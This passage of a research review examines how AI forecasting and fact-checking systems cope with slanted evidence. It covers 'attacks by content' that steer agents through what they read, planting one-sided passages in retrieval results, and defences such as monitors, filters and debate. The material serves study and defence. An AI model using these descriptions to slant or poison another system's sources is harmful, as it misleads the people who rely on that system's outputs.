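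The last column comes from a separate test in which Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence again, without its earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained important material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 answered yes and quoted a passage from each side on about two-thirds of the claims where they had wrongly returned a direction. On claims where a direction was correct, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. So these two models could usually identify the conflict when asked about it, even though it hadn't changed their verdict.

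Asking a model to list the evidence for and against a claim before judging it helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but its rate of wrongly labeling one-sided evidence as conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. In nearly half of the three-model panel's voting errors, two models outvoted a third that had declined to give a direction.

These rates depend on labels that are hard to apply. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found substantial agreement between annotators overall, but didn't report it separately for the conflicting class. In a trial, Xu asked two people to label 20 claims. One labeled three claims as truly conflicting and the other labeled two, with no overlap. Some of the models' errors may therefore be defensible readings of the evidence. For example, a reader who had to sum up the evidence on masks in one word might choose "refutes."

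A forecaster can express mixed evidence as a probability between 0 and 1. But if it relies on a checker's one-word verdicts, it starts without the information that the evidence was mixed. Unlike readers of slanted evidence, Xu's models had the advantage of receiving both sides. Even a forecaster that retrieves the missing reports can go wrong if it passes them to a judge that keeps only one side.

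### When fact-checking can restore missing context

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) makes the best case for fact-checking as a defence. An "attack by content" influences an AI agent through the information it reads, without hidden instructions, and the term covers bias and omission as well as lies. Schlichtkrull argues that agents should respond as careful human readers do, by searching for other sources and investigating who wrote the text. The proposed procedure has five steps: choosing which claims to check, retrieving evidence, assessing the sources, deciding what to believe and explaining the decision to the user.

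In an experiment, 19 models each decided which of 60 misleading documents, on subjects such as charity appeals, health and finance, to include in a summary for a user. Given only the documents, the models included between 62% and 98% of them. Adding a sentence that refuted each document lowered the rates to between 3% and 77%. A critical note about the source worked better for every model, with rates between 0% and 50%, and using both lowered the rates to between 0% and 32%.

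Schlichtkrull wrote each fact-check to refute its document, so the experiment shows that models can use a good fact-check, but not that an automated system would produce one. Slanted evidence may contain no false statement to refute, so a useful note would instead supply context, such as "the tram failed its safety trial on 28 April". The notes about sources may apply better to slanted evidence, because a publisher's record of one-sided reporting is relevant even when every statement is true. Giving only the outlet's name had little effect in Lu and Zhang's experiment, but a written account of a publisher's habits gives a model much more information.

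The evidence a checker retrieves can help a forecaster even when the verdict doesn't, and may be more useful than the verdict. A checker that looks up the minister's remark may find a report of the failed trial while confirming that she made it. If the checker returns only "supported", the forecaster learns nothing new and misses the report, which contains the fact it most needs. Kekatos and colleagues note that automated checkers generally don't record which document settled a question, whereas professional fact-checkers publish their sources so that readers can repeat the check.

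This works best when the missing fact is public, shares some words with the claim and clearly bears on the question. The failed trial meets all three conditions. The season-ticket example is harder because a search for the company's announcement may not return the identical one from last year. In the selected-experts example, checking each quotation would confirm that three economists expect growth, but it wouldn't show how many others the reporter had asked. A search for "survey of economists on growth" might show what other economists expect, but a checker would run it only if it was already looking for selection.

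The first step of Schlichtkrull's procedure could also let slant through. Checking every claim thoroughly takes a lot of work, so an agent may accept some after a quicker check if the stakes are low or the claim is almost certainly accurate. Claims in a slanted article often seem minor or obviously accurate. An agent would probably not put much effort into checking whether a bus company has stopped selling season tickets, so it would not run the search that might have shown why the company stopped.

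Schlichtkrull suggests that agents also consult databases of earlier fact-checks, since misleading claims often recur. This should help with half-truths whose omissions a fact-checker has already explained, such as a vaccine story that leaves out the number of people vaccinated, but it will rarely help with a local question that is a few weeks old. Schlichtkrull also acknowledges that the best systems correctly verified only 60% to 65% of real claims, and that attackers can plant material in the sources a checker consults. A publisher with enough true but favourable tram stories could fill the checker's search results as well as the forecaster's.

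## Checks that look for slant instead of falsehood

A fact-checker gives every true report the same verdict, so a check for slant has to compare the reports with something other than the facts they state. Some checks compare each passage with the claim it appears to support. Others compare the passages with one another, with coverage the reader hasn't seen, or with the writer's likely purpose. All of them can cast doubt on honest evidence, and few published tests measured how often this happens.

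### Comparing each passage with the claim

Hu and colleagues built Grounded Monitor to warn a model when a feed promotes a claim that no single post directly supports. A post directly supports a claim if the claim must be true whenever the post is accurate. For example, a copy of the official closure notice directly supports the claim that an airport has closed, while reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers only make it plausible.

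GPT-4.1-mini reads each post and decides whether it directly supports the claim, merely makes it plausible, counts against it or has no bearing on it. The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

promotion score = (direct + plausible − against) / (half the number of posts, rounded up).

Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. The alarm goes off if the score is at least 0.5 and no post gives direct support. The model still receives every post, after a warning that the claim is unverified.

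The alarm flagged 144 of 158 misleading feeds (91.1%) and 7 of 158 ordinary ones (4.4%). However, the ordinary feeds were random posts about the same event, and most did little to promote the claim. Their average promotion score was 0.09, compared with 0.90 for the misleading feeds.

A harder comparison uses 80 feeds that Hu and colleagues built in the same way around non-rumour claims, which the source data labels as true. These feeds promoted their claims about as strongly as the misleading ones did (0.89), yet only 38.8% of them contained direct support. The paper gives no alarm rate for these feeds, but its averages imply one between 40% and 61%. The upper figure assumes that all 49 feeds without direct support triggered the alarm. An average score of 0.89 allows at most 17 feeds to fall below the threshold, so at least 32 of those 49 must have triggered it.

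Four small models then judged the 158 rumours and 80 non-rumours with and without the monitor. A decision counted as correct if the model accepted a non-rumour or declined to accept a rumour. Accuracy was 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points higher with the monitor. When Hu and colleagues replaced the real names and regenerated the feeds, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points, and accuracy with the monitor was between 68.3% and 76.8%.

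A model that accepted no claims would have scored 66.4%, because two-thirds of the claims were rumours. The monitor also added an "uncertain" option, which counted as declining. Much of the gain could therefore come from accepting fewer claims of every kind. The monitor discards no posts, so its harm is measured by the number of true claims that a model stops accepting.

No report published before an event can establish that the event will happen, so for a forecast the alarm depends almost entirely on how lopsided the reports are. The three favorable tram reports would set it off. Adding the reports about the failed trial and the late brakes would lower the score to (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33, and the alarm would stop. Both results are sensible, but the alarm would also go off if the reports said that the tram had passed its trial, the drivers had finished their training and the city had printed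 the timetable, even if this evidence was honest and strong.

In the bill example, the alarm goes off whenever at least four of the five reports are favourable. When the reports are drawn at random, this happens for 34% of the bills that will pass and 9% of those that will fail. The one-sided publisher's five favourable reports always set it off. An alarm is therefore some evidence of selection, but with honest reports it is also evidence that the bill will pass. A forecaster that responded by distrusting the reports would often discard a correct signal.

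A quoted prediction could cause the opposite error. If the ministry "confirms" that the line will open on 20 June, that claim follows from the statement, so a classifier might count the statement as direct support and suppress the alarm.

The monitor would suit forecasting better if it checked the present facts on which a forecast depends. A report can establish, for example, that the tram has passed its safety trial. Hu and colleagues suggest something similar for conclusions that rest on several posts, which is to list the premises and link each one to the post that supports it. If a forecaster found no support for the claim about the trial, it could search for that evidence next.

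### Comparing the passages with one another

Wu and Saxena designed a filter called BiasDef to remove the kind of one-sided passages they had used to slant a model's answers. It looks for a group of passages that are unusually relevant to the question and lean the same way.

In their tests, a search first returned 20 candidates for five places. BiasDef scores each candidate for relevance and for lean, using the polarization score. It then tries different relevance cut-offs and measures how much the leans above the cut-off differ from those below it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

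KL = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)).

Here P(i) is the share of passages above the cut-off whose lean falls in band i, and Q(i) is the same share below it.

Suppose the five most relevant of 20 reports on the bill are all favourable, as are five of the other 15. With two bands, favourable and unfavourable, the divergence at that cut-off is ln 3, or 1.10. If two of the next five reports are favourable, extending the cut-off to the top ten reduces the divergence to 0.34. BiasDef would therefore flag the top five. It then unflags any whose lean resembles that of the other reports, adds reports whose embeddings are close to those still flagged, and removes the whole group.

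The table compares BiasDef with two older methods, MMR and SMART, which favour passages unlike those already chosen. The retrieval score measures how well each method finds relevant Wikipedia pages.

| Filter | Retrieval score, nothing added | Retrieval score, five one-sided passages added | Share of added passages that reached the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.06–0.07 | 92–93% |
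| MMR | 0.34 | 0.26–0.27 | 22–23% |
| SMART | 0.35 | 0.26–0.27 | 21% |
| BiasDef | 0.56 | 0.48 | 19% |

Wu and Saxena report that BiasDef reduced the shift in the answers' lean 6.2-fold compared with SMART, the best rival, and 8.8-fold compared with no filter. These figures seem to be averages of the ratios from six tests, and one of the ratios for SMART was about 20. Dividing SMART's average shift by BiasDef's gives about a fourfold reduction, which is still substantial.

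When nobody had added any passages, BiasDef still lowered the retrieval score by about an eighth. MMR and SMART lowered it by nearly half.

The loss could be worse when the evidence is one-sided because the facts support one answer. On 10 May, the articles that best match a question about the tram's opening date may all report the failed trial, while lower-ranked articles are older features with mixed views. BiasDef could misclassify the agreement among the top articles as manipulation and remove the most important fact in the search results. Wu and Saxena found that the filter did not make answers more neutral when nobody had added passages, which suggests it doesn't routinely remove strong views. But their main test used controversial questions, on which genuine sources tend to disagree.

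BiasDef also depends on the slant being blatant. It missed 9% to 29% of added passages that were both highly relevant and clearly one-sided, compared with 31% to 93% of those that lacked either property.

*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) describes a system that extracts statements about causes and effects from each piece of evidence and compares them in pairs. It flags possible cherry-picking if two pieces describe the same kind of causal relation but have dissimilar or opposite causes or effects. In one example, the first piece of evidence is an argument for testing a whole population for COVID-19 because it would find hidden carriers, and the second is an argument against it because it would keep many people away from work unnecessarily.

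This rule detects disagreement within the evidence, but slanted evidence often contains no disagreement. The system could flag a balanced set of reports on the bill and pass a set of five favourable ones. It also can't assess claims that involve no causal relation, and it found no such relation in 850 of 2,783 claims from AVeriTeC.

On 60 claims chosen to suit its rules, the system's best F1 score was 0.50, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.67. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a system's verdicts are right with how many cases it catches. On AVeriTeC, the system scored between 0.27 and 0.43, depending on its settings and on how Rebboud and colleagues treated cases where it gave no verdict. These scores cover all its verdicts together, so they don't show how many cherry-picked sets it caught or how many others it wrongly flagged.

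### Comparing an article with other coverage

To detect an omission, a checker usually needs to know something about what the article could have included. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, built OmiGraph, which looks for this in news articles on similar topics from the previous three days. It splits those articles into sentences, and a language model compares them with sentences from the target article to judge whether the article left something out, and why. A neural network then combines those judgements with the output of an ordinary misinformation detector.

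In one case, a post accused Chicago officials of adopting a policy to protect criminal immigrants. OmiGraph found a report that the city was suing the Trump administration over a threat to its funding, along with the mayor's explanation of the city's position.

Adding OmiGraph raised the F1 score of a detector based on BERT, an older language model, from 0.71 to 0.75 on English posts and from 0.79 to 0.84 on Chinese ones. Across nine detectors and both languages, the average gain was 0.054. However, the test items were labeled "real" or "misinformation", so the gain may be little evidence that OmiGraph helps with articles that are true but slanted. The BERT detector with OmiGraph misclassified about a quarter of the English items. The paper doesn't report what share of genuine items the detector flagged.

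Part of OmiGraph's success may also come from learning what misinformation typically looks like. In one variant, a language model guessed what an article might have omitted, without seeing any other coverage. That variant kept more than half of the improvement on the English posts.

Honest articles also leave things out. In samples of 500 items per language, real news more often simplified complex issues, while misinformation more often omitted comparative figures and opposing views. A forecaster would especially want the comparative figures because they include base rates. But a three-day window can miss older context, such as last year's notice that the bus company was suspending season-ticket sales for the spring.

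*RCMN* shows how hard it is to identify an omission without other coverage. Its dataset contains 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had examined. Omission or selective presentation was the main problem in 17.6% of the misleading messages, and fabrication in 16.1%. Five models received each message, its speaker and some context, but not the fact-check.

The models' accounts of how readers would interpret the messages fully matched the reference answers 84% to 97% of the time. The models were much worse at identifying what made a message misleading, with F1 scores averaging 0.17 to 0.52 across the categories. For omission, the scores ranged from 0.09 for Gemma 4 12B to 0.46 for Claude Fable 5.

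The models' F1 scores for recognising messages that were not misleading ranged from 0.03 to 0.39. The scores may be low because the models wrongly flagged many honest messages. But the dataset had only 63 clearly honest messages, so wrongly clearing a small share of the misleading ones would also produce a low score.

### Searching for the other side

A forecaster can look for what an article omitted instead of judging the omission. After reading the three favorable tram reports, it could search for reasons the line might open late, such as a failed safety trial or a delayed delivery. This discards genuine evidence only if the forecaster lacks room for every report and drops some to fit the new ones.

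However, a search for opposing evidence also selects reports by the side they favour. In the bill example, someone who looks for five unfavourable reports will find them in 95% of pools even if the bill is going to pass. If the forecaster adds those five to the five favourable reports it already has and treats all ten as a fair sample, it will forecast 30% whether the pool contains 15 favourable reports and five unfavourable ones or the reverse. The correct forecasts for those pools are 96% and 0.7%. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate how many reports each side has, or find the few reports that could settle the question.

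A search that finds nothing can also be informative. Readers of open news can rarely infer much from silence, but a forecaster knows what it searched for. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the tram has failed a safety trial. If the tram has failed one, the search has a 90% chance of finding a report. If it hasn't, the search has a 5% chance of returning something that looks like such a report. Finding nothing would lower the probability of a failed trial to

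(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 4%.

The evidence that language models benefit from seeing both sides is encouraging but indirect. Wang and colleagues included RAFTS as one of their comparisons. In this method, a model uses retrieved evidence to write opposing arguments about a claim before judging the claim. RAFTS had F1 scores of 0.60 in English and 0.74 in Chinese, compared with 0.56 and 0.70 for the same model judging the text alone. The gain could have come from the retrieved evidence or from the opposing arguments. Both approaches did worse than the trained BERT detector.

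### Rival advocates

People with opposing interests can do some of this searching for the reader. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed advocates who can withhold facts but cannot state false ones. Suppose one advocate wants the bill to look likely to pass, another wants it to look unlikely, and both know that the pool contains 12 favourable reports and eight unfavourable ones. If the reader's forecast is above the 68% that the full pool supports, the second advocate gains by revealing more unfavourable reports, and if it is below, the first gains by revealing more favourable ones. The forecast can therefore settle only at 68%. Unlike the unravelling argument, this one doesn't require the reader to be suspicious of missing reports.

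Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied rivals who choose in advance what to investigate and cannot hide the results. Under their assumptions, more competition never reduces what the audience learns and tends to increase it. This result requires each rival to be able to produce any information that the others could. The bus company might want the public to know how safe the tram is, but it doesn't meet this condition because it can't run its own safety trial of the tram.

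In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. They could show the judge quotations that software had checked against the text. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate. Selective but genuine quotations can therefore be informative when both sides supply them.

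*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. In both studies, the questions had known answers and someone always argued for the right one.

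Rivalry between sources doesn't expose slant when only one side publishes. The builder, the ministry and the tram's manufacturer may all want the line to look punctual, while nobody has much reason to publicise a delay. The sources then look independent but share an interest, so reading several of them is much the same as reading a single one-sided publisher.

A forecasting system can assign a model to argue the neglected side, but that model needs to run its own searches. If the models on both sides have only the three favorable tram reports, neither can mention the failed trial. Even a good search won't reveal that the brakes will be late if only the manufacturer knows.

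Rival advocates don't have to discard any evidence, but Koehler's experiments with economists showed that giving both sides equal space can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. The model also has to weigh the two cases against each other, and Zhang and Stadie's forecaster never hedged on the direction when two articles conflicted.

### Inferring the writer's purpose

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Deceptive Intent Shielding. An analyst model reads a piece of evidence and describes what its author seems to want readers to believe. The model making the decision reads that description before the evidence.

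The tests used 4,800 false claims, each with invented supporting evidence that GPT-4.1 had revised to remove obvious errors. Models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with it. Warnings from GPT-4.1 lowered the rating to 2.81, while warnings from GPT-5 lowered it only to 3.37 and those from Qwen 2.5 72B only to 3.51. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it had revised the evidence. Across pairings of the model that wrote the warnings and the model that rated the claims, the warnings reduced average belief by 8.4% to 40.9%.

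Because all the evidence was fabricated, these results don't show whether the method can distinguish slanted evidence from honest evidence. A warning that made models doubt everything would also have lowered their belief in false claims. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 classified about 99% of the invented evidence as directly or indirectly supporting the claim it accompanied. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports it, so this result shows only that GPT-5 could tell which side the evidence supported. The method's main drawback would be reducing belief in true claims backed by genuine evidence, and Wan and colleagues report no test of how much the warnings do this.

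The messages in *RCMN* came from real public debate, and many were misleading without being fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.96 for recognising intent to distort, while the other four models scored between 0.42 and 0.82. GPT-5.6 Sol had also extracted the evidence behind the reference labels, so its score may be too high.

The writer's purpose is useful mainly as a clue to the rule used to select the evidence. Even a reader who identifies that purpose correctly can't tell from it how much to discount a report, or whether the report has a slant that nobody intended.

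A source's motives can also make its report more convincing, as when a manufacturer admits that its brakes will be late even though it has reason to hide the delay. A general warning about the manufacturer's motives could lead a model to discount one of the best reports it has.
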